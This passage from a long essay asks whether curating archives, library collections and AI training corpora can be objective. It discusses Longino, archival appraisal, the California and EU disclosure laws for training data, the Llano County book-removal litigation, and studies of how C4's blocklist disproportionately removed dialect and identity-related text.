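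Two imaginary archives show why that premise is too strong. Each has room for ten boxes on the rent strike. The first keeps papers from the landlord, the tenants and the city's inspectors. The second fills all ten boxes with the landlord's papers and describes them to readers as a complete history of the strike. Archivists chose the contents of both, so the two are equal on non-interference. If both also followed written rules that any trained colleague could apply, they are equal on impersonal standards too. The second is still less balanced under any plausible reference, and it does worse on accountable procedure because its description is false. We can therefore conclude that the first archive is fairer without deciding which sense of objectivity matters most.

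In general, one collection is fairer than another if it does at least as well in every relevant sense and better in at least one. This rule settles some comparisons but leaves many open. Suppose a third archive gives the landlord and the tenants five boxes each, while a fourth divides the space by number of people, so that the landlord gets a single folder. The third is more balanced if the reference is equal space for each side, and the fourth is more balanced if it is equal space for each person. Someone has to choose between these references, and critics are right that the choice involves values. But the archive with ten boxes from the landlord is still less fair than either of these, because it does worse by both references.

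Most writers who exposed the values in selection did not conclude that one selection is as good as another. Ham plainly rejected that idea, since he wanted a more representative record and proposed ways to get one. Trouillot criticised theorists who treat history as "one fiction among others". He wrote that if he invented a massacre by American troops and forged documents to support it, the result would be a fake, not fiction. Buildings, bodies and censuses limit what historians can honestly say. Schwartz and Cook doubted that anyone could be a detached observer, but they wanted archivists to answer for how they used their power, which would be pointless if every use were equally good. Desai and colleagues hope that affected communities will help set the criteria for toxicity and quality, so they too think that builders can make better or worse choices.

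Zinn concluded instead that because archivists cannot avoid politics, they should use their work to promote peace, equality and justice. This doesn't follow from that premise alone, since a defender of landlords could accept it and recommend filling the archive with property deeds. Zinn's case also depends on his claim that American society was unjust, which he argued for separately. He asked archivists to press for public access to government documents and to collect material about the lives of ordinary people. Someone who only wanted a more complete record could support both proposals.

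Harris comes closest to the stronger conclusion. He wrote that even if there is a reality behind the records, it is ultimately unknowable, and that archivists should see themselves "not as referees but as contestants". If this were literally true, nobody could say that one collection misrepresents the past more than another. Yet in the same article he criticised archivists for exhibitions that told a single story of the struggle against apartheid and excluded competing ones. He also represented the National Archives in the official investigation into the apartheid government's destruction of its files, which suggests he thought their loss had made the record worse.

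## The view that objectivity belongs to the procedure

Officials destroyed the apartheid government's files in secret, so nobody outside could ask for their reasons or object in time. An archive could instead publish and explain its rule for discarding papers, list the papers it plans to discard, and hear objections first. The rule would still express somebody's values, but the selection can be objective on the view that objectivity depends on how people make their choices and answer for them. Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Zinn and Harris wrote about values in selection.

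### Longino and Douglas

The philosopher Helen Longino made a well-known argument for a view of this kind in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), which is about science rather than archives. She argued that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. For example, anthropologists could interpret the chipped stones of early humans as weapons that men used for hunting or as tools that women used for gathering and preparing plants. The stones fitted both accounts, so the choice depended partly on what the anthropologists already believed about men and women. Researchers rarely notice an assumption that all their colleagues share, but someone who doesn't share it can point it out.

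Longino therefore thought that objectivity belongs to a community and comes in degrees. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions:

- its members can publish criticism in recognised places, such as journals
- critics and defenders share some standards that both can appeal to
- the community's views change over time in response to criticism
- nobody wins an argument just by having more power

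A corpus builder can partly meet the first condition by publishing its rules online. The third is harder to meet, because objections must sometimes change the corpus.

Longino's argument is harder to apply to a corpus because it concerns theories, which can be true or false, and a decision to keep a web page is neither. But builders usually defend their decisions with claims that people can check. If they say a classifier picks out well-written text, a critic can ask trained readers whether they agree.

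Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), distinguished eight senses of the word and argued that none reduces to another. In one sense, "detached" objectivity, people may have values but may not use them in place of evidence. Douglas thought this was worth demanding, but not freedom from all values. Her term "procedural objectivity" can be confusing here, because it refers to results that come out the same whoever follows the procedure, which impersonal standards provide. Accountable procedure is closer to what she called "interactive objectivity", where people with different views argue until they agree.

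In later work Douglas explained what values may properly do. Every decision risks error, and values help determine which errors are worse. The threshold of a quality classifier is a good example. Suppose the classifier correctly estimates a probability q that a page is good. Let a be the harm of keeping a bad page and b the harm of losing a good one. Keeping the page has an expected harm of (1 − q) × a, and removing it has an expected harm of q × b, so the builder does least harm with this rule:

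keep the page if q ≥ a / (a + b)

If keeping a bad page is as bad as losing a good one, the filter should keep any page that is more likely to be good than bad, which means a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if keeping a bad page is nine times as bad as losing a good one. The builder has to judge that ratio, because it can't be measured from the page. But the builder can publish the ratio with reasons, and a historian can reply that losing the only account of a rent strike is worse than the builder assumed. By contrast, a builder who marks down tenants' pages because he dislikes tenants has let his values replace the evidence about the page.

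### Three ways to choose among 300 boxes

Archivists have developed several appraisal methods that fit this view. Suppose the city housing department has 300 boxes of papers from the time of the 1970s rent strike, and the city archive has room for 20.

In 1972, the year he became president of the West German Federal Archives, Hans Booms argued that archivists cannot appraise without values and should take them from the society that produced the records. An archivist following his method would read the newspapers and council debates of the 1970s to find out what people then thought important, and draw up a documentation plan for others to examine. If the strike had been front-page news for months, the plan would include it, and the archivist would look for the boxes that best documented it. If the newspapers had ignored the strike, the archivist might discard the boxes, even if historians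 now find it fascinating. This method restrains the archivist's own preferences, but it lets whoever had a voice in public debate at the time decide what is kept. By the early 1990s Booms had moved towards studying the functions of the offices that made the records.

Helen Samuels, an archivist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped introduce the *documentation strategy* in the mid-1980s. Cox quotes a later definition in *The Documentation Strategy and Archival Appraisal Principles*, under which people who create, manage and use records work together on a subject, an activity or a region. They analyse what they want to document, identify the problems with its records, and plan how to ensure that adequate documentation survives.

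Archivists who followed Samuels would therefore start with a subject instead of the boxes. They might choose housing in the city and meet officials, landlords, tenants' groups and other archives. They could find that the landlord's firm still had its ledgers, while the two hundred families had left almost nothing. The city archive might then keep fewer boxes on rent payments and spend the money on interviews with former strikers. The result would depend partly on whom the archivists invited to the meeting. Cox stresses that the strategy supplements other methods of appraisal, and admits that its supporters had not settled whether they wanted a representative record or something else.

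Terry Cook, who with Joan Schwartz attacked the myth of the neutral archivist, developed *macroappraisal* at the National Archives of Canada from about 1990. Archivists using it decide which government functions matter most before they look at any records. Cook wanted them to pay particular attention to interactions between citizens and the state, including those in which citizens resist or change what officials intended. In the housing department, these interactions would be inspections, complaints and eviction disputes. Cook's archivist would probably fill many of the 20 boxes with complaint files from the years of the strike, which Schellenberg's preference for senior offices would put at risk.

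The three archivists could end up with quite different boxes, but each could explain the choice, and a critic would know what evidence to bring. A tenant could show Booms's archivist that the local newspaper depended on landlords' advertising. She could complain to Samuels's archivist that nobody had invited her association, and to Cook's that strikers had organised in kitchens and churches, where they never met an official. The procedural view does not determine which archivist chose best.

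### Archivists' methods applied to training data

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) proposed bringing such procedures to machine learning. They placed ways of collecting data on a scale from "laissez-faire", such as crawling the web, to "interventionist", such as a curated archive. They wanted builders to choose a point on the scale deliberately, but did not think one point was right for every project.

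To learn how a curated archive works, Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives at Stanford, which collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. Selection there has four levels. A mission statement names the subjects the archive covers. A collection policy specifies what the archive will and will not collect, and where to look. Curators then appraise each set of papers for its fit with the mission, rarity, authenticity and future value. Finally, processors go through the folders and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Committees handle the mission and policy, professional staff do the rest, and archivists record their decisions. Jo and Gebru wrote that such layers of review were "unheard of" in machine learning.

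They tried the method on WebText, OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. WebText had no mission statement, so they drafted one describing it as material for experiments with language models and not for commercial use. They also drafted one for a companion dataset of American English from people who rarely write online. Its collection policy listed older people, rural areas, immigrant neighbourhoods and places with poor internet access. To reach these groups, staff could search community archives, send out recording kits and collect oral histories. Committees that included subject experts would decide what to do about extremist or sensitive text. Full-time data collectors would belong to a professional body with a code of ethics, so that they could refuse when an employer told them to cut corners.

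Jo and Gebru conceded that this would be slow and expensive at the scale of machine learning, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep data private. They also acknowledged that selecting data gives power to the people who select it, but they thought having several layers of people involved would spread that power more widely than leaving the choice to a single engineer.

A committee could review the decisions that apply to every page of a modern corpus, even though it could not read the billions of pages themselves. For example, it could discuss the share given to each of Olmo 3's 24 topics in a few meetings, and read a sample of what each filter removed.

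Builders of open corpora have since adopted parts of the proposal. The Pile came with a datasheet, a format Gebru helped devise that answers standard questions about a dataset's origin and uses. ROOTS, for which native speakers set the thresholds, is probably the closest a large corpus has come to layered review. Documentation has spread much further than the rest of the proposal. Neither project, for example, gave the volunteer at the history society a way to appeal the removal of a page.

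### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

Legislators have turned part of this view into law. Disclosure laws require companies only to describe the training data they used, while other rules set requirements for the data itself.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on twelve topics. The statute contains no penalties, but the state could probably sue under its unfair competition law.

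The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This duty began in August 2025 for new models and applies from August 2027 to models already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must fill in. Regulators have been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines as large as those for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover this duty.

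OpenAI has published a document under each law. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in a few short paragraphs. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form about one model and its later versions.

| Question | Required in California | Required in the EU | OpenAI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
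| What text did the company use? | Sources or owners, types of data, approximate number of data points | Names of large public datasets, main websites crawled, size within one of three ranges | Common Crawl, its own crawler, partners, users and synthetic data; over 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Why did it select or process the text as it did? | How the data serve the system's purpose; the purpose of any cleaning | No reasons for selecting data | To improve performance, accuracy, "quality and safety" |
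| What did it remove? | Only whether it cleaned or modified the data | General measures against illegal content | Types of filter, with no thresholds or word lists |
| How can outsiders object? | No procedure | No duty to respond; voluntary answers to rights holders about particular websites | Users can opt out, people can request removal of some personal information, and site owners can block the crawler |

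On the EU's form, companies report the size of their text data in one of three broad ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would fall in the same range as a corpus five thousand times smaller. To protect trade secrets, including the precise way companies curate their data, the European Commission also decided that they need not disclose the exact mix of sources. The form's section on removing content covers illegal material and expressly excludes "data selection practices" meant to make a model more capable. That exclusion covers the typical quality classifier, so a company can comply fully without mentioning the filter that removed the most text.

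Even the list of websites would not help the volunteer much. Companies must name only the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content scraped, and a history society with a few dozen pages is unlikely to be among them. The European Commission recommends that a company disclose, if the society asks, whether it trained on material from the site, but the company does not have to. If a filter had removed the page about the rent strike, the volunteer would not find out which filter or why.

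Companies were slow to publish even this much. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that there were no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. The start of enforcement seems to have helped. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, reported that it had found 39 summaries by early August 2026 and thought another 20 models should have one. Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

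The lab mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. Most companies that used Common Crawl did not say which snapshots they used, so outsiders cannot look up the pages. No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month later, does not list them either. It gives kinds of site instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The form also asks whether the company has licensed data from rights holders, with boxes for yes and no. OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and ticked that.

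OpenAI's two documents also give different dates. In the Californian document, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018. In the European document, it dates the crawled material from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Both could be true if someone else did the early crawling, but a reader cannot tell whether that happened.

### xAI's challenge to the Californian law

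Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to Popular AI, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the reasoning. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives customers information about a product. He therefore applied a test of medium strictness, which requires the state to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI had a "distinct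 possibility" of winning under this test but had not shown that this was likely.

xAI had also argued that the state was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting the data behind them. Bernal found nothing in the statute to suggest this, and no plan to regulate or censor models because of their datasets. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid a model whose data looked politically biased, and he thought they were entitled to. The law therefore relies on customers for much of its effect. They can leave, but the company need not answer them, so the law does little to satisfy Longino's condition that criticism should lead to changes.

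The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should review such laws leniently when they help accurate information about products to circulate. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and xAI must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

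### Orr's criticism

Even if California wins, the result might not be much accountability. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that people who know what is in a dataset still don't know why its makers included it or how to contest the decision. For example, the leading companies run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Orr doubts that a more detailed list of contents would solve this.

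He also argues that builders work by trial and error and write the documentation afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers then can't see where the builders hesitated or what alternatives they rejected, so the result looks inevitable. This applies to careful documentation as well as vague summaries. Archivists reduce the problem by recording decisions as they make them, which Jo and Gebru also recommended for datasets.

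Orr's criticism applies to the European form more than to the Californian statute, which requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning. But the statute does not specify how detailed the answer must be. OpenAI answers in one sentence that it processes data with various techniques "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". Nobody could use that sentence to argue that a particular filter was a mistake. To give a useful reason, a developer would have to name the filter, the test on which it raised the score and the kinds of page it removed. Companies may have good grounds to keep some of this secret, though the Dolma team published such reasons for many of its filters.

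### A slanted corpus with excellent records

The most serious objection to the procedural view is that people can document a slanted corpus perfectly. Suppose a federation of landlords trains a model to answer questions about housing. Its published policy excludes tenants' accounts unless a court has confirmed them, on the ground that angry people exaggerate. Staff log every page they remove and answer each tenant's complaint by quoting the policy. The federation has stated its criteria, given reasons, kept records and accepted challenges, yet hardly anyone outside it would call the corpus objective.

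A defender of the view can reply that the federation is only pretending to be open to challenge. It does badly by Longino's conditions, since no complaint ever changes the policy and tenants have no authority in the discussion. Outsiders could test this by reading the record of complaints to see whether any had succeeded, and whether the federation applied the same doubts to landlords, who also exaggerate. This reply works, but it makes the view much more demanding than any disclosure law, because a company would have to take criticism seriously and sometimes act on it.

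Even in a sincerely open discussion, critics can correct only the faults that one of them notices, so an assumption that everyone shares will survive. Discussion also does not always produce agreement. Tenants and landlords may still want different kinds of balance after a fair hearing, and someone will have to decide.

The makers of Dolma 3 released its text, so Ceron and colleagues could compare the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. The comparison doesn't establish what the ratio should have been, but anyone who objects to it can propose a different filter and test the result, and anyone who uses a model trained on the corpus can allow for a possible lean. Outsiders can do neither for GPT-6 Astra, whose corpus may be more balanced than Dolma 3 or much less so.

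An accountable procedure is therefore a weak guarantee on its own. Someone who hears that a corpus is objective will probably expect more than a builder who can explain every choice. The procedure is more useful for checking other claims, such as that a corpus is balanced or that any competent selector would have chosen the same pages. Outsiders can test these claims only if the builder has published its rules and recorded what they removed.

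## Whether an outsider can tell selection from censorship

Judges can order officials to hand over emails that the public never sees and to testify under oath, and US judges have used such evidence in disputes over library books. Asheim thought the difference between selection and censorship lay in the selector's attitude, so these cases test whether an outsider with plenty of evidence can tell the two apart.

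The readers who sued relied on the First Amendment, which stops US governments from abridging free speech. It applies to public and school libraries because governments run them.

### Two Supreme Court cases

The fullest recent ruling is *Little v. Llano County* (2025), about a county library in Texas. The judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, argued at length over two older Supreme Court cases.

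In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students sued a school board that had removed nine books, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. The board had called the books anti-American, anti-Christian and "just plain filthy". Four justices thought that a board breaks the law if its decisive reason for removing a book is to deny students ideas it dislikes, but that it may remove a book for being "pervasively vulgar". A fifth justice, Byron White, agreed only that a trial court should first establish the board's reasons. Since no opinion had five votes, courts still disagree about whether *Pico* settled anything.

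In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave libraries money for internet access if they installed filters against obscene or otherwise illegal material. Four justices relied on the broad discretion libraries need in choosing books, quoting a manual that tells librarians to "separate out the gold from the garbage". In dissent, David Souter wrote that "we can smell a rat" when a library removes a book for reasons unrelated to wear, age or low demand.

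### Seventeen books in Llano County

Llano County has about 21,000 people and three library branches. In the summer of 2021, some residents began complaining about children's books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The library director, Amber Milum, had bought them because she thought children would enjoy them. Two of the residents kept borrowing the books so that nobody else could. Ron Cunningham, who leads the county's governing body, and one of its commissioners told Milum to remove the books, and she did.

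That autumn a Texas legislator circulated a list of 850 books, most of them about race or sexuality. Bonnie Wallace, a resident, sent Cunningham the titles on it that the library held and complained of "pornographic filth". Within a week of receiving Wallace's list, Milum removed eight of the books on it without reading any of them. Barbara Baker, a librarian, refused to help, calling the removals censorship, and Milum later fired her for insubordination, among other reasons. The commissioners then replaced the library's advisory board. The new board included several of the campaigners and soon closed its meetings to the public.

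By the end of the year, the library had removed 17 books:

- seven humorous children's books about bottoms and farts
- Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, which has drawings of a naked toddler
- *It's Perfectly Normal*, a sex-education book with cartoons of sexual activity
- the eight books from Wallace's list: two on the history of American racism, five on sexuality or gender, and a Catwoman story

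Seven library patrons sued in April 2022. The county replied that Milum had simply been weeding, librarians' term for the routine removal of books. She had used a standard method called CREW (Continuous Review, Evaluation and Weeding), which has six grounds for removal, whose initials spell MUSTIE. The patrons' lawyers define these grounds in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Prelogar, Chiarello and colleagues, 2025), a request for the Supreme Court to hear the case. Most of the six have a rough counterpart in building a corpus.

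| Ground | Meaning | Nearest step in making a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Factually inaccurate | Hard to automate without an answer key |
| Ugly | Worn out beyond repair | Rules about form |
| Superseded | A new edition or better source exists | Keeping the latest of several near-identical pages |
| Trivial | No discernible literary or scientific merit | Quality classifier |
| Irrelevant | Does not meet the community's needs and interests | Language detector and topic weights |
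| Elsewhere | Easy to borrow from another source | Removing exact duplicates |

An outsider can check some of these grounds easily. Milum testified that *In the Night Kitchen* was worn and that few people borrowed it, but conceded that people had borrowed it regularly and that the library had no record of damage. The head librarian, Martina Castelan, testified that at least 11 of the removals broke the county's own weeding rules, and the county's lawyers did not cross-examine her.

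Castelan accepted that the rules allowed the removal of two books on gender. One had been borrowed only once, in 2016, and nobody had borrowed the other, *Being Jazz*, since 2017. But she would have kept *Being Jazz* because the library had only one or two books about being a transgender teenager. Her reason is close to Schellenberg's test of uniqueness, which MUSTIE lacks.

In March 2023 the trial judge found that the county's explanation was probably a pretext. Staff had examined the books because people objected to their contents, whether or not the books qualified for weeding. Impersonal standards don't prevent this, because staff can still choose which books to check. Suppose a thousand books in a library are worn or unread, and staff check only the 17 that residents have complained about. Every removal could satisfy the rules, yet the complaints would explain why staff removed those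 books and kept the others.

The judge ordered the library to put all 17 books back while the case continued. The order also barred it from removing any other book for any reason, which ruled out ordinary weeding.

### Three judges and three answers

The county appealed, and in June 2024 a panel of three Fifth Circuit judges gave three different answers. Jacques Wiener and Leslie Southwick agreed that a library may not remove a book mainly to deny readers ideas the library dislikes, but may remove one because it is inaccurate, pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable. Wiener thought the county had removed all 17 books improperly, while Southwick thought nine of the removals were probably lawful. The third judge, Stuart Kyle Duncan, rejected their test and would have let the county remove all 17. The panel therefore ordered the library to return the other eight books.

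Wiener and Southwick disagreed about more than half the books, although they applied the same test to the same evidence. They agreed about the eight books from Wallace's list, most of which dealt with race, sexuality or gender. They disagreed about the book about a farting leprechaun and others like it, and about *In the Night Kitchen* and *It's Perfectly Normal*, which people had objected to for crudeness or nudity. Someone who thinks a drawing of a naked toddler is unsuitable for children may be expressing an opinion about nudity or judging what suits a child, and the two are hard to separate.

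One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a motive test works better for removals along political lines than for removals on grounds of taste. That would make the test harder to apply to a corpus, because many filters remove text for being badly written or obscene.

### The full court's reversal

The Fifth Circuit then reheard the case with 17 judges. On 23 May 2025, ten of them ruled that readers cannot use a right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books, and the other seven dissented. The majority dismissed the patrons' free speech claims and overruled a 1995 decision that had applied *Pico*'s motive test to school libraries. Only seven of the ten joined the part of the opinion that called a library's collection decisions government speech. Duncan, who wrote the opinion, used the words "We hold" when summing up that part, although it did not have a majority.

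Duncan, writing for the ten judges, reasoned that earlier cases had stopped governments from blocking speech between private people, but none had required a government to supply anyone with a book. Readers who wanted one of the 17 books could buy it or borrow it elsewhere. And if readers could sue over a removal, they could also sue over a refusal to buy, since they end up without the book either way.

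Duncan also thought no judge could apply a motive test consistently. He wrote that "Judges might as well flip a coin" and cited the panel's disagreement as proof. When he asked whether a library could remove a racist book by a former Klansman because it disliked the book's views, the patrons' lawyers said no. But in his view, judging a book inaccurate or unsuitable often amounts to disliking its viewpoint.

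Duncan then cited the weeding manual against the patrons, who had described weeding as neutral maintenance. The Texas manual for CREW recommends removing "outdated philosophies on ethics and moral values" and unbalanced books on immigration. A handbook from the American Library Association recommends removing items that reflect stereotypes. Duncan was right that this advice favours some viewpoints over others. The advice is hard to reconcile with the association's *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025), which maintains that librarians must curate "without favoring any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The association could more easily defend a narrower rule that lets librarians apply professional values as long as they apply them to every book.

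### Curation as speech

The seven judges who went further relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression by whoever compiles it. It had earlier held that a city expresses itself when it chooses monuments for a park. By the same reasoning, a library's choice of books expresses the message "These books are worth reading". The library need not agree with any of them, and nobody thinks a library that holds *Mein Kampf* is praising Hitler.

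Duncan supported this with the example of an early public library in New Hampshire, where novels made up only 2 percent of the collection in 1834. Many educators at the time thought fiction corrupted readers. Librarians have since changed their minds about novels, but they still choose what they think people should read.

If the choice of books is the government's own message, the government may favour a viewpoint, and a reader cannot complain in court that the collection isn't neutral. Like Zinn, and like Schwartz and Cook, the seven judges denied that collecting could be neutral. But Schwartz and Cook concluded that archivists should answer for their choices, while the judges concluded that the Free Speech Clause doesn't require a library to do so, although voters could still object.

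### The dissent

Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, argued that the patrons were not demanding that the county supply any particular book. The county could remove *They Called Themselves the K.K.K.* if the copy fell apart, but not to suppress its ideas. He thought judges could often tell the difference, because they assess motives in many other kinds of cases. Here, there was evidence that officials acted within days of political complaints, that a director had not read the books, and that removals broke the library's own rules.

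Higginson also defended the distinction between removing a book and declining to buy it. A library may decline a book simply because it is short of money. Once it has bought the book, its staff have judged it worth having, so removing it needs more explanation.

At the hearing, a judge asked the county's lawyer whether a library could remove every book about hunting. The lawyer thought the Free Speech Clause would allow it but hoped political pressure would prevent it.

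The ten judges in the majority decided that readers could not challenge Llano County's choice under the Free Speech Clause. They neither found that the county had chosen fairly nor overturned the trial judge's finding about motive. So the ruling is weak evidence that outsiders cannot recognise censorship. The trial judge recognised it fairly readily after a two-day hearing with seven witnesses, though an outsider without the emails and testimony would have known much less.

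On 8 December 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Little v. Llano County*, according to SCOTUSblog. That left the ruling in force in three states but did not endorse it.

### Iowa and Florida

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Iowa and several neighbouring states, had rejected the government speech argument in August 2024. The case concerned an Iowa law that bans school libraries from holding books that describe or depict sex acts. The judges thought the public would not see the choice of books as government speech, because the shelves hold so many conflicting books that a government speaking through them would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". Duncan replied that this confuses the contents of the books with the act of choosing them. Despite rejecting Iowa's argument, the Eighth Circuit lifted the order that had blocked the law (Education Week, 2024).

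That disagreement between the two courts has since narrowed. In *Penguin Random House v. Robbins*, decided on 6 April 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges described the 2024 view as only "doubts" and did not settle the question. They ruled that even if a school library is not government speech, it is part of the curriculum, so a state may restrict its books for any reason reasonably related to legitimate educational concerns. They also held that *Pico* decided nothing about the First Amendment. Their reasoning about the curriculum would not extend to a public library like Llano County's.

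Iowa's law avoids the problem of motive by using an impersonal standard. It refers to a legal definition of six kinds of sex act, and the Eighth Circuit found it clear enough for librarians to apply. Much like a word blocklist, it can exclude a whole book because of one passage. In July 2026 Penguin Random House and other publishers filed a new complaint about nine books that they think Iowa schools should never have removed, including George Orwell's *1984* and Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. An outsider can easily check whether a school has followed the rule, but that does not make the rule a good way to choose books.

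Two federal judges in Florida reached opposite results in 2025. In August, Judge Carlos Mendoza of the Middle District of Florida rejected the state's claim in *Penguin Random House v. Gibson* (2025) that removing school library books is government speech. He wrote that the label "only serves to stifle disfavored viewpoints", according to EveryLibrary's *Florida Right to Read Decision is a Positive Far Beyond the State*. In September, another judge upheld a school board's removal of *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. A lawyer on the losing side said that the judge had relied heavily on the Llano ruling, according to Publishers Weekly's *Tango Plaintiffs Plan an Appeal to the 11th Circuit*.

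Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports that Florida's lawyers told a federal appeals court in April that a state could lawfully fill school libraries with only Republican authors, or only men. Three of the dissenters in *Pico* had conceded that school boards may not use their discretion in a "narrowly partisan or political manner", so Florida was claiming more power than those dissenters would have allowed.

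In October 2026, a divided panel of the same court ordered current and former Florida school board members to testify about why they removed particular books. Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* reports that board members can keep private their reasons for adopting a general removal policy, but not their reasons for applying it to particular titles. Applied to a corpus, the same distinction would let builders keep private their discussions of a filter's design, where they make most of their choices.

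### Corpora compared with library shelves

The patrons in Llano County knew books were missing because they tried to borrow them and couldn't. Someone who asks a chatbot about the 1970s rent strike has no comparable way to notice that the volunteer's page was not in the corpus.

Even if the volunteer found out, the developer's published rules might not reveal its motive, just as Llano County's respectable weeding rules did not reveal why Milum had checked those 17 books. An outsider would need to know when the developer added the history society's site to a blocklist, who asked for it, and whether anyone read the page. Companies could record these details, but the disclosure laws in California and the EU do not require them to.

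Higginson's suspicion of removals is less useful for a corpus. James Ho, one of the judges in the majority, imagined a library that has to accept or refuse a dead person's whole book collection. If the library accepts the collection and discards a few volumes, it is hard to say whether it has removed them or declined to acquire them. Corpus builders are in this position with every crawl, so having the volunteer's page and dropping it is no sign of a bad motive.

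A filter normally runs on every page, so the kind of selective checking that exposed Llano County is also less likely. An outsider would have to ask why the builder chose the filter, or why someone added a particular site to a blocklist by hand.

The argument that curation is speech also fits a corpus less well than a library. A library's shelves are open to the public, and readers know that the staff chose the books. Most companies keep their corpora private, so the selection conveys no message to outsiders, though publicly released corpora such as Dolma are closer to a library's shelves. A company with a private corpus could still argue that it expresses itself through the model's answers, or, as xAI has argued, that a law compels it to speak by making it describe its data. If US judges treated a private corpus as its maker's expression, a law requiring that corpus to be objective would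 be hard to defend.

The main limit of the comparison is that a private developer is not a public library. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company may build a corpus entirely from landlords' writing, and tenants could not use *Pico* to stop it. Public libraries also spend taxpayers' money and serve everyone in the area, so their readers have a stronger claim to fair treatment than a company's customers do. The comparison is closer when a government decides what a developer must leave out, as it does under China's list of 31 risks. The developer is then in much the same position as Milum was when she removed books because county officials told her to.

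## Whose writing the filters remove

A corpus filter treats every page alike, unlike the staff who checked books in Llano County, but its standards may still not be impersonal. Competent selectors applying impersonal standards should mostly agree, but different filters often don't. A uniform rule can also remove some people's writing far more often than other people's. Researchers have measured both problems by running filters on text whose authors or subjects they know something about.

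### The word list behind C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the people who compiled C4's blocklist wanted to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word there does very little harm, because a user can still type it, but the same mistake in filtering a corpus deletes a whole page.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It therefore removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, since the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others. Length by itself could explain much of this. If each word on a page has a small probability p of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of n words survives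 with this probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a page's removal, a page of 500 words has a 5 percent chance of being removed and a page of 5,000 words has a 39 percent chance. A long interview with a former rent striker would therefore be much more likely to be removed than a short notice from the landlord, even if both used equally polite language.

To see what the list had removed, the team sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The team also tested whether pages that mention particular identities were more likely to disappear, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

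PMI = log [ p(mention and removal) / ( p(mention) × p(removal) ) ]

A word's score is zero if mentioning it makes no difference to the chance of removal, and positive if the word and removal occur together more often than by chance. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity.

The best-known result concerns dialect. The team used software trained on 60 million tweets to estimate whether a text resembles the English of mainly Black, Hispanic or white areas of the United States. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents labelled African-American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled white-aligned.

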